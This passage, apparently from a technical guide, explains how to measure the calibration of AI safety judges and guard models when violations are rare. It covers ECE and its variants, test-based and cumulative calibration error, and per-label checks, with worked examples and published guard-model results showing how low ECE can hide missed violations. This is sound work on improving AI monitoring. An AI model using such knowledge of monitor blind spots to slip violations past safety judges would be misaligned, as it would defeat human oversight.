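The formula above compares violation scores with violation rates. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this as the usual form for two classes. Many guard-model studies instead use the form common for more than two classes, which compares confidence in the verdict with the share of verdicts that are correct.

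In the worked example, three of the four groups have a verdict confidence above 0.9. With ten equal-width bins, the top bin therefore contains 9,900 outputs: the 9,500 scored 0.002, the 300 scored 0.05 and the 100 scored 0.95. The verdicts on these outputs have an average confidence of 99.6%, and 99.2% of them are correct. The verdicts on the remaining 100 outputs have a confidence of 60%, and 84% of them are correct. The ECE is again 0.0069.

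A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Here the top bin's point is almost on the diagonal, and the other point lies above the diagonal, as it would for a judge that was too cautious. The diagram doesn't show that half of the judge's flags are wrong.

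If the team plots violation scores instead, the failure is obvious. The points for scores of 0.40 and 0.95 are far below the diagonal, at observed violation rates of 0.16 and 0.50.

Even that diagram doesn't show how many outputs each point represents, so two diagrams that look identical can have very different ECEs, as *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper mentions larger markers for larger bins, or confidence intervals, as possible solutions. It also warns that overstated and understated risks within a bin can cancel out, both in the diagram and in the ECE.

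### A judge that gives every output the same score

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are violations, a judge that gives every output a score of 0.01 can't help find them, but its ECE is exactly zero. All the outputs fall into one bin, whose average score equals its violation rate. ECE computed from the judge's confidence in its verdicts is also zero, since the judge is 99% confident and right 99% of the time.

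In the worked example, the judge that catches half of the violations has the worse ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists this among ECE's main disadvantages. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) makes the same point about verdict confidence, showing that ECE is zero for any number of bins if a judge's confidence in its verdicts always equals its overall accuracy.

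The constant-score judge is calibrated, so a better estimate of calibration error would not reveal that it fails to distinguish violations from compliant outputs. Detecting this requires measuring how well the scores separate the two, which the Brier score partly does.

### Changing the bins or their weights

Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, many of them designed to fix problems with ECE. The table shows some of the common ones, calculated for the violation scores in the worked example.

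| Measure | Change from standard ECE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ECE | none (ten bins of equal width) | 0.0069 |
| Equal-count bins, ten | 1,000 outputs in each bin | 0.0069 |
| Equal-count bins, 100 | 100 outputs in each bin | about 0.010 |
| Bias-corrected ECE | subtracts the error due to chance | about 0.006 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | squares the gaps before averaging, then takes the root | 0.051 |
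| Maximum calibration error | takes the largest gap | 0.45 |
| Region-balanced ECE | weights all sufficiently full bins equally | 0.23 |

Equal-count bins prevent one bin from absorbing nearly all the data. With ten of them, however, the top bin has to contain 1,000 outputs, half of them from the lowest-scoring group. The bin's average score is 15.1% and its violation rate is 8.2%, so the diagram now shows that the judge overstates the risk, but not that the error reaches 45 percentage points. The expected calibration error doesn't change, because mixing the badly calibrated groups with accurate ones reduces the gap and increases its weight by the same factor. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model whose calibration looks poor between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins and good with equal-count bins.

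More bins can isolate the miscalibrated groups. With 100 equal-count bins, the outputs scored 0.95 and those scored 0.40 each get their own bins. The ECE rises from 0.007 to about 0.010, but the increase is noise. The lowest group fills 95 bins. At its score of 0.002, the expected count is 0.2 violations per bin, but most of the bins contain either none or one. Every bin therefore shows a gap, even though the group as a whole is perfectly calibrated.

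Matsubara and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of a well-calibrated model tested on 6,000 cases. Its ECE rose from 0.014 with ten bins to 0.038 with 100 and 0.114 with 1,000. Adding bins also doesn't remove a real difference in calibration between classes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), models that detect medical conditions had a much larger calibration error on positive cases than on negative ones, whatever the number of bins.

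**Bias correction** removes this kind of noise. One version repeatedly draws random violation rates around the observed ones, recalculates the ECE each time and subtracts the average increase. This helps when small bins make a good judge look bad. In the worked example, the ECE already looks good despite the judge's errors on violations, and the correction lowers it slightly further.

**The maximum gap** reveals the failure if the team uses violation scores. With verdict confidence in ten bins, the largest gap is 0.24, in the group where the judge seems underconfident. The maximum is also unstable. If the judge gave a single compliant output a score of 0.75, that output would be alone in its bin and raise the maximum from 0.45 to 0.75. In one test on 30,000 cases, Matsubara and colleagues' well-calibrated model had a maximum gap of 0.90 but an ECE of only 0.004. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves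 the measure out of its evaluation because sparse bins and rare events can distort it.

**Region-balanced ECE** avoids some of this problem by ignoring bins with too few outputs and weighting the others equally. The three occupied bins in the worked example have gaps of 0, 0.24 and 0.45, which average 0.23. This average is a much better warning, but it depends on the minimum bin size and on how many accurate bins are included. The metric also doesn't measure calibration in sparse regions, where a judge's high scores often are.

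Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a different kind of measure. They prove that ECE can stay below $1/N$ while the risk from overconfidence, as they measure it, grows without limit. One wrong verdict given with near-certainty is enough. Their calibrated size ratio (CSR) penalises such verdicts heavily:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-\text{confidence}_i}.$$

A ratio of 1 indicates good calibration, and higher values indicate overconfidence. The worked example has a ratio of 1.08. Their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 for a calibrated judge, so the result is within one standard deviation of 1 and the test wouldn't detect the failure. Each of the 19 misses scored at 0.002 counts as 500, while a false alarm scored at 0.95 counts as only 20. Random variation in the number of those misses therefore hides the effect of the 50 false alarms.

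### Test-based calibration error

Matsubara and colleagues propose test-based calibration error (TCE), which uses a statistical test instead of measuring the size of the gap between scores and observed rates. They sort the scores into bins and test whether each score is compatible with the observed rate in its bin. In their experiments, they reject a score if the binomial test gives a probability below 5%. TCE is the percentage of scores rejected.

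The first test used simulated data. A model was trained on data where the outcome occurred at one rate, then tested on 6,000 cases with the same rate or a different one.

| Outcome rate in training | Outcome rate in test | ECE | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 | 96.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0094 | 95.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

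The model in the last row predicts half as many cases as occur, but its ECE is practically the same as that of the well-calibrated model in the first row. Their TCE values differ clearly.

The researchers then trained five kinds of model on each of nine real data sets with a rare class. On one for classifying web pages, the ECEs ranged from 0.004 to 0.023, so all five models looked well calibrated, but TCE rejected between 40% and almost 100% of their scores. The model with the lowest ECE had a TCE of 60%. Equal-count bins gave similarly small errors, between 0.002 and 0.024. On the abalone data set, a random forest had the lowest ECE, but TCE rejected 34% of its scores, compared with less than 8% for three other models. Most of the abalone scores fell into a single bin, so ECE did little more than compare the average score with the overall rate.

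However, TCE does not solve the problem in the worked example. With one bin per score, the test rejects the 200 outputs scored 0.40 or 0.95 and accepts the other 9,800, so TCE is only 2%. TCE corrects for the small size of the probabilities, but it still counts every output equally, and few outputs have high scores.

Bin size also affects the result. Matsubara and colleagues required each bin to hold at least 5% of the data, which would be 500 outputs here. If the three upper groups shared such a bin, its violation rate would be 16.2%. The test would then reject all three scores, including the score of 0.05, which is accurate.

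TCE also depends on the amount of data, because smaller errors become statistically significant in a larger sample. In the simulations, TCE for a well-calibrated model rose from 7% with 6,000 cases to 19% with 60,000, while a badly calibrated model tested on 60 cases had a TCE of zero. TCE therefore shows how much evidence there is of miscalibration, not how large the errors are. Lane adds that TCE's complicated definition may limit its use.

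### Published results for guard models

Most published calibration figures for safety judges are ECEs measured on benchmarks, where harmful items are far more common than in real traffic. Later studies followed the approach of Liu and colleagues (2024), who used 15 bins of verdict confidence, reported ECE as a percentage and considered anything above 10% poor. In their study, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for AI responses, at 11.4%.

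These averages cover benchmarks of very different composition. The table shows two of them.

| | ToxicChat | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 362 of 2,853 (13%) | 239 of 239 (100%) |
| Harmful prompts that Llama-Guard missed | 53.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-Guard's ECE | 11.0% | 68.1% |
| WildGuard's ECE | 19.8% | 6.3% |

Llama-Guard's ECE was six times as high on HarmBench as on ToxicChat, but the model missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. The share of harmful prompts could explain most of the difference. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so the ECE there can't exceed the average distance between the scores and 1, which means Llama-Guard's average score was at most 0.32. If it scored ToxicChat's harmful prompts about as low, they would account for roughly 9 percentage points of ECE, because they make up only 13% of that set. Liu and colleagues measured 11.0%.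 The kind of prompt may also matter, since ToxicChat's prompts come from users of an online demo and HarmBench's were designed to elicit harmful output.

Having more harmful items in a dataset doesn't always raise the ECE. WildGuard's ECE was lower on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful and a tendency to answer "unsafe" causes no errors. Adjusting its scores with contextual calibration reduced its ECE on HarmBench to 0.1% but doubled it to 39.0% on ToxicChat. A judge that called every prompt unsafe with complete certainty would have an ECE of zero on HarmBench, as the constant-score judge does in the worked example.

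By contrast, all nine guard models had an ECE of 0.0% on the responses Liu and colleagues collected from GPT-4 to adversarial prompts. The researchers attribute this to the attacks failing, which led GPT-4 to give clear refusals that were easy to classify. A perfect ECE on such responses does not show how the guard models would score a violation.

They also found that a judge's ECE varied widely depending on which AI system wrote the responses. Llama-Guard2's ECE, for example, ranged from 5.8% on responses from Qwen to 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Those subsets contained only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is probably noise. In Matsubara and colleagues' simulations, a well-calibrated model tested on 30 cases had an ECE of 23%.

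Newer results are mixed:

- *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be more robust to changes in wording. This reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails, a benchmark of AI responses, but Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.29. More than half of the BeaverTails responses in Liu and colleagues' sample were harmful, so compliant cases do little to hide the errors there.
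- Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.0875 for their LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in their comparison.
- *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found an ECE of 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label. Rescaling the scores with a single fitted number reduced it to 1.5%.

Lek and colleagues also measure the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, because confident mistakes matter more in deployment. In the worked example, that share is 0.84% (34 misses and 50 false alarms). Like the ECE, it looks small because the denominator includes thousands of easy compliant outputs.

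*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When scores are that extreme, ECE nearly equals the error rate. At a 1% violation rate, a judge that always answered 0 would have an ECE of 1%. Such scores also leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

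Averaging over benchmarks can hide these differences in composition. *CorrectGuard* (2026) evaluates models that estimate whether a guard model's verdict is correct. It calculates ECE separately on 13 data sets and averages the results with equal weight. That average reflects the mix of data sets, which may be quite different from a deployed system's traffic.

### When a low ECE is informative

The average violation score can differ from the true violation rate by at most the ECE, as long as both come from the same outputs. This limit is useful if a team estimates the total number of violations by adding up the scores. In the worked example, the scores add up to 169, compared with 100 real violations. The excess of 69 equals the ECE multiplied by 10,000, because all the errors are in the same direction.

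An ECE of 0.0069 is therefore large compared with a violation rate of 0.01, though it would be negligible at a rate of 0.5. A team should report the violation rate next to the ECE. The violation rate is also a natural benchmark, because it equals the ECE of a judge that scores everything at 0. Another simple check is the ratio of expected to observed violations, here 1.69, which shows whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that gives every case a score equal to the violation rate also passes this check, with a ratio of 1.

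ECE also works better when scores are spread over many bins and both violations and non-violations are common. It can help compare two versions of a judge on the same labelled outputs with the same bins. Comparisons across data sets of different sizes are less reliable, because ECE tends to be higher on smaller samples.

For rare high scores, the formula itself shows how much a low ECE can guarantee. If a bin contains a share $w_b$ of the outputs, its gap can be no larger than

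$$\frac{\text{ECE}}{w_b}.$$

In the worked example, 1% of outputs are flagged, so an ECE of 0.0069 allows a gap of up to 0.69 on those outputs. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 would require an ECE below 0.0005, but even a perfectly calibrated judge with the same four scores would get an ECE of about 0.001 by chance on 10,000 labelled outputs. Labelling the 100 flagged outputs and counting the violations would reveal the error directly.

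## Checking calibration separately on violating and flagged cases

The worked example contains 100 flagged outputs and 100 true violations, with 50 outputs in both groups. The overall ECE hardly reflects either group, so a team might measure calibration on each one separately. This works for the flagged outputs, which have a score of 0.95 even though only 50% of them break the rule. It doesn't work for the true violations, because all of them break the rule whatever score the judge gives, and even a perfectly calibrated judge gives some of them low scores.

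### Four checks with similar names

At least four checks go by names such as "class-wise" or "class-conditional" calibration. The table applies them to the worked example.

| Check | Outputs compared | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Per class score | all outputs, by the score for "violation" and again by the score for "compliant" | 0.0069 both times |
| Per verdict | flagged and passed outputs separately | 0.45 for flagged, 0.0024 for passed |
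| Per score band | outputs in a chosen range, here 0.4 and above | 0.345 |
| Per true label | violating and compliant outputs separately | 0.45 for violating, 0.012 for compliant |

The two values of 0.45 are equal by coincidence.

The check per class score comes from classifiers with many classes. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, give the usual formula. With $c_k$ as the score for class $k$ out of $K$, the error is

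$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(\text{class } k \mid c_k) - c_k\bigr|.$$

With many classes, this also tests the scores of classes that the classifier didn't choose. A judge has only two classes, and their scores add up to 1. If the violation score is $s$, the score for "compliant" is $1-s$, and its gap is

$$\bigl|(1 - P(\text{violation} \mid s)) - (1-s)\bigr| = \bigl|P(\text{violation} \mid s) - s\bigr|.$$

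This is the same gap as for the violation score, so the check adds nothing to the ordinary ECE. Panchenko and colleagues also use "class-wise calibration" to mean correcting scores with a separate adjustment for each class.

The argument for checking calibration separately for each verdict is that people always see a confidence together with a verdict. Gupta and Ramdas tested this check on a standard ten-class image classifier. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545 almost exactly. However, the classifier was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class, and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. Across four classifiers, the calibration error was often two to three times as high when Gupta and Ramdas computed it separately for each predicted class.

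Their formula weights each verdict by how often it occurs, which brings back the original problem when violations are rare. In the worked example, the weighted total is 0.0069 again, because 99% of the verdicts are "compliant". A team has to report the two verdicts separately or give them equal weight. Equal weights would give the worked example an error of 0.23. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) use equal weights in *The Confidence Trap* to study how language models choose between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations. On one data set, Qwen2.5-7B had an ordinary ECE of 0.106, but its error was 0.052 when it predicted a male pronoun and 0.162 when it predicted a female one.

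Checking calibration by verdict or score band groups outputs by something the judge reports, so someone who receives a flag with a score of 0.95 can look up how often such flags are right. They can't use the result for "true violations" this way, because they don't yet know whether the output is a violation.

### Why the check per true label doesn't measure calibration

Among true violations, the observed violation rate is 1 in every bin, so the gap in each bin is 1 minus the average score in that bin. The "calibration error" on violations is therefore 1 minus the judge's mean score on them. On compliant outputs, it is the judge's mean score.

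When 1% of outputs are violations, a judge that flags every output with a score of 1 has a calibration error of 0 on violations, even though 99% of its flags are wrong. A judge that gives every output a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated overall, but its error on violations is 0.99.

Using squared errors doesn't help. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) consider a calibrated forecaster that always reports the base rate $p$. Its mean squared error is $(1-p)^2$ on positive cases and $p^2$ on negative ones. At a base rate of 1%, these errors are 0.98 and 0.0001. They conclude that this pair of errors, the stratified Brier score, mixes calibration with sharpness, which is how decisively the scores separate cases.

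This check can be very misleading. In the worked example, suppose a team replaces the two inaccurate scores with the observed violation rates, changing 0.40 to 0.16 and 0.95 to 0.50. The judge is now perfectly calibrated on these outputs, but its mean score on violations falls from 0.55 to 0.28, so its "calibration error" on violations rises from 0.45 to 0.72.

There is an exact formula for how high a calibrated judge scores violations. Let $\pi$ be the violation rate and $s$ the violation score. If the judge is calibrated, a share $s$ of the outputs with score $s$ are violations, and the average score over all outputs is $\pi$. The mean score on violations is then

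$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{violation}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s \cdot s]}{\pi} = \frac{\pi^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s)}{\pi} = \pi + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\pi}.$$

For compliant outputs, the share is $1-s$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{compliant}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]}{1-\pi} = \pi - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{1-\pi}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{violation}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{compliant}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

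*Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2023) derives this for models that predict a patient's risk. The difference is called the coefficient of discrimination, which the statistician Tue Tjur proposed in 2009. It is 0 for a calibrated model that predicts the same risk for everyone and 1 for a perfect model.

After the exact recalibration, the scores in the worked example have a variance of 0.00273. Dividing this by 0.0099 gives 0.276, the difference between the mean scores on violations (0.283) and compliant outputs (0.007). A low mean score on violations therefore indicates that a calibrated judge can't separate them well from other outputs, not that its probabilities are too low. To average 0.9 on violations at a 1% violation rate, a calibrated judge would need 90% of the largest possible variance, so it would have to recognise nearly all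 violations with near certainty.

The formula also provides a rough test for miscalibration, because a calibrated judge's scores cannot have a variance above $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.0099 here. The original scores in the worked example have a variance of 0.0104, so they must be miscalibrated. But the test requires a good estimate of the violation rate. After a random sample of 1,000 labels, the rate could still be as high as 1.8%, which would raise the limit to 0.0177, and the judge would pass.

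Measures computed separately for each true label are still useful. Prati and Johari prove that a measure is unaffected by the violation rate exactly when it depends only on how the scores are distributed within each true label, as recall and the false-alarm rate do. Class-conditional conformal prediction, a method for deciding when to abstain, also treats each true label separately, but it limits error rates rather than calibrating scores.

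### Are the scores for rare violations too low?

In an influential paper, *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) report that models trained on unbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability that cases of the rarer class belong to it, "despite ostensibly good overall calibration". They propose drawing many balanced samples of the training data, calibrating a model on each and averaging the results.

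Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Towards understanding the bias in decision trees*, object that the finding rests largely on small estimates for cases that turned out to belong to the rarer class, when even perfect probabilities would be small for those cases. They cite one of their earlier simulations, in which the outcome occurred about 0.2% of the time and none of a million cases had a true probability above 0.06. A model that knew every true probability would give 0.06 or less even to the cases where the outcome occurred. It would also never predict the outcome at a threshold of 0.5, but only because the threshold was too high.

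Wallace and Dahabreh also gave a theoretical reason, a known bias in logistic regression, a standard method for fitting probabilities. In a special case they discuss, the estimated log-odds are off by about

$$\frac{\pi - 0.5}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases. Phelps and colleagues calculate this for 500 cases and a rate of 2%. The bias is −0.049, which lowers a probability of 0.5 only to 0.488. When the outcome is rare, the formula is close to −1 divided by twice the number of positive cases. The bias therefore matters only if the training data contains a handful of violations, and it can't explain very low scores in larger data sets.

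Models also don't all err in the same direction. Phelps and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, decision trees grown until they perfectly separate the training cases overestimate how common the rarer class is. The proof covers training sets with a single positive case that is unrelated to the predictors, so we can infer little from it about language-model judges. But it does show that rarity alone doesn't make predicted probabilities too low, and the judge in the worked example also overestimates the risk.

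The 2012 claim is right only in warning that overall calibration can look good while scores for rare cases are badly wrong. A judge may understate the risk of violations, for instance because of the overfitting that Lyu and colleagues studied. But showing this requires finding a group of outputs with similar scores whose violation rate is higher than those scores, not just low scores on known violations.

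The same objection applies to one argument for the remedy. Wallace and Dahabreh report that it greatly improved results on the rarer class with little effect on overall calibration. In the worked example, undoing the exact recalibration would show the same pattern, raising the mean score on violations from 0.28 to 0.55 and the ECE only from 0 to 0.0069, but it would make the scores much less accurate. Averaging many models may still help for other reasons.

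### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives the most detailed published comparison of safety judges' error rates and calibration by true label. Hu combined seven public benchmarks, taking 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful. The items range from harmful requests and insulting statements about groups to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Their chance-corrected agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the items from one benchmark, Aegis.

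Six general-purpose models with downloadable weights chose between "flag" and "do not flag" for each item. Hu measured their confidence in each verdict from the token probabilities of the two answers. Five of the models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all six are far weaker than today's best models, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the best current judges.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items |
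|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

OLMo-2-7B has nearly the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B has by far the highest ECE and flags most of the benign items.

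Hu describes Llama as almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items, where its ECE is 0.030. A judge that flagged everything with full confidence would have a perfect ECE on these items, and Llama is a milder case. It flags most items of either kind, with an average confidence of roughly 90%. About 92% of its verdicts on harmful items are correct, which happens to match its confidence, but only 15% of its verdicts on benign items are. Someone who sees a flag from Llama doesn't know whether the item is harmful, and the error rates imply that only about 52% of its flags are right on this balanced set. OLMo's flags are right about 82% of the time, but only about 63% of the items it passes are benign.

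These error profiles partly depend on the format of the question. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to the two answers, Gemma and OLMo each switched between mostly missing harmful items and mostly raising false alarms on two of the three benchmarks tested. On a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo missed 80% of the harmful items and raised false alarms on 3% of the benign ones before the swap. Afterwards, it missed 2% and raised false alarms on 73%.

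All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the two answers' logits by a single fitted number, the temperature. Values above 1 pull scores towards 0.5. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and a temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.999 into 0.68. On items not used for fitting, scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama's fell from 0.368 to 0.118 and OLMo's from 0.125 to 0.048. Scaling did not change the verdicts, so OLMo still missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu fitted the temperatures on sets that were half harmful, so the improvement may not carry over to traffic with few violations. Asking the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10 also gave a lower ECE than the unscaled token probabilities for all six models.

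Hu then simulated passing the half of the items that each model was least confident about to a person. Every model had a lower error rate on the remaining half than on the full set, but the relative drop varied widely. The rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma and from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. Temperature scaling can't improve these results, because it doesn't change which items a model is least confident about. The error rates combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show how many harmful items remained undetected.

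The study also includes four guard models of similar size. All four had a lower ECE and a lower false-alarm rate than the general-purpose average. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 4% for ShieldGemma to 19% for Aegis, compared with the general-purpose average of 33%. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which partly explains its result. WildGuard missed only 11%, but its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

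### How a low violation rate hides errors on harmful items

Hu's figures make it possible to estimate what the ECE would be if violations were rare. For each output $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 minus the verdict confidence if the verdict is correct, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. The ECE adds up these differences within each bin, takes the absolute value, sums over the bins and divides by the number of outputs $N$. Within a bin, the total is the sum of a part from violating outputs and a part from compliant ones, and the absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values:

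$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_{i \in b} d_i\Bigr| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_{\substack{i \in b\\ \text{violating}}} d_i\Bigr| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \Bigl|\sum_{\substack{i \in b\\ \text{compliant}}} d_i\Bigr|.$$

The first term on the right is the ECE on violating outputs multiplied by their share $\pi$, and the second is the ECE on compliant outputs multiplied by $1-\pi$. With the same bins throughout,

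$$\text{ECE} \le \pi\,\text{ECE}_{\text{violating}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{ECE}_{\text{compliant}}.$$

At a 1% violation rate, OLMo's ECE could therefore be at most 0.01 × 0.310 + 0.99 × 0.063, or about 0.066, roughly half its value on the balanced set. Its error on harmful items contributes only 0.003 of that. This assumes that the harmful and benign items in real traffic resemble those in the benchmarks.

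The ECE also can't be lower than the compliant part minus the violating part. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has the second-lowest ECE on benign items, that minimum is 0.135. So at a 1% violation rate, OLMo would have the lowest ECE of the six models by a wide margin, even though it misses 54% of the violations.

Hu also compares the models by weighted error, which is the false-alarm rate times the share of benign items plus the miss rate times the share of harmful items. Misses can be given a higher weight. With equal weights and a 1% violation rate, OLMo again does best of the six, with a weighted error of about 0.10, but a judge that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of only 0.01. Even if a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, never flagging would still do better, at 0.10 compared with 0.15 for OLMo.

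The limit on ECE is often far above the actual value because errors on violating and non-violating outputs can cancel within a bin. In a perfectly calibrated judge they cancel completely, so the ECE is 0, even though the errors per true label are above 0 unless every score is 0 or 1.

### Checking score bands

Checking calibration within bands of the violation score is a better way to find miscalibration in rare high scores. For each band, a team adds up the scores to get the predicted number of violations, counts the labelled violations, and calculates an exact binomial interval for the violation rate. The table shows the results for the worked example, with all outputs labelled.

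| Score band | Outputs | Predicted violations | Violations found | Violation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 9,500 | 19 | 19 | 0.2% (0.1% to 0.3%) |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 15 | 15 | 5% (3% to 8%) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 16 | 16% (9% to 25%) |
| Above 0.5 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 50% (40% to 60%) |

In the two upper bands, the average scores of 40% and 95% lie far outside the intervals. The thousands of easy outputs in the lowest band no longer affect the result, and the table shows the direction and size of each error.

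Intervals are essential because the high bands contain few outputs. An interval that includes the average score does not prove calibration. If 95 of the 100 flagged outputs had been violations, the interval would run from 89% to 98%, so the true rate could still be several points below the score. The lowest band also needs many labels, because with one violation among 500 labeled outputs, its interval would extend to 1.1%, more than five times the judge's score.

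A team should choose the bands before it sees the labels, and one boundary should be the threshold at which the judge blocks or flags outputs. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that an analyst can change a calibration result, deliberately or not, by choosing different bins. Errors can also cancel within a wide band, as they can within an ECE bin.

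Checking more bands raises the chance of a false warning. With four independent bands and 95% intervals, that chance can reach 19% for a calibrated judge. Using 98.75% intervals keeps it at 5% or less. The failures in the worked example are large enough to remain obvious with these wider intervals.

Bands are easy to combine with the weighted sampling described earlier. If every output within a band had the same chance of selection, the team can count labels without weights. If selection also depended on the score within the band, the team needs to weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability, and the simple binomial interval no longer applies.

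Some published measures resemble a band check but divide by the wrong total. For example, Lek and colleagues report the rate of highly confident errors. In the worked example, that rate is 0.84%, but dividing the false alarms by the number of highly confident flags would give 50%.

A judge can pass a band check overall and still fail on particular kinds of output. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies language models that choose the better of two answers. These judges may favour longer answers, the answer shown first or answers from their own model family. The paper defines bias for a group of cases as the group's largest calibration gap in any confidence band. The same definition would suit safety-rule judges, with groups based on the rule, the language or the AI system that wrote the output. When violations are rare, though, each band within a group may contain only a few of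 them.

### A calibration check without bins

Cumulative calibration error avoids having to choose bands. The team sorts the outputs from the lowest score to the highest and keeps a running total of the label minus the score. With $y_j$ as the label of the $j$-th output, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ as its score, the total after $k$ outputs is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j - s_j), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

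If the judge is calibrated, the plotted total stays close to zero. It falls where the scores are too high and rises where they are too low, and its slope over any stretch is the average error there. In the worked example, the total is roughly flat for the first 9,800 outputs, then falls with a slope of −0.24 over the outputs scored 0.40 and −0.45 over those scored 0.95.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues summarise the plot by its greatest distance from zero (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric) and by its range, the highest point minus the lowest (the Kuiper metric). The range equals the largest total error over any continuous stretch of scores, so it finds the worst band without anyone having to specify it. Overstated risk at high scores can't cancel understated risk at low scores, although it can when only the predicted and observed totals are compared.

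In the worked example, the range is about 0.007, nearly the same as the ECE. On its own it looks just as harmless, because it also divides by all 10,000 outputs. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore compare it with the variation expected by chance,

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j(1-s_j)}.$$

For a calibrated judge and a large sample, the range averages about 1.6 times $\sigma$ and exceeds 2.5 times $\sigma$ only about 5% of the time. Here $\sigma$ is 0.0008, so the range is about 9 times $\sigma$ and the scores are clearly miscalibrated.

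Like TCE, the scaled value measures the strength of the evidence and grows with the number of labels. With a random sample of 1,000 outputs, it would typically be about 3, close enough to 2.5 that the check could easily miss the failure. A team gets a much clearer result by labelling only the 200 outputs with scores of at least 0.40 and computing the cumulative error on those. The range is then 0.345, or about 13 times $\sigma$. Selecting outputs by score doesn't bias the check, because a calibrated judge has to be calibrated at every score.

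The cumulative measure's main advantage over ECE is that it needs no compromise between wide and narrow bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the range approaches zero for a calibrated model and stays above zero for a miscalibrated one. ECE stays above zero even for a calibrated model if the bins get narrower without each gaining more cases. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) uses the Kuiper metric for these reasons. The proofs concern a version of ECE that weights each bin by its width on the score scale instead of by its number of cases. In the worked example, that version would be 0.15, which is a much better warning than 0.0069.

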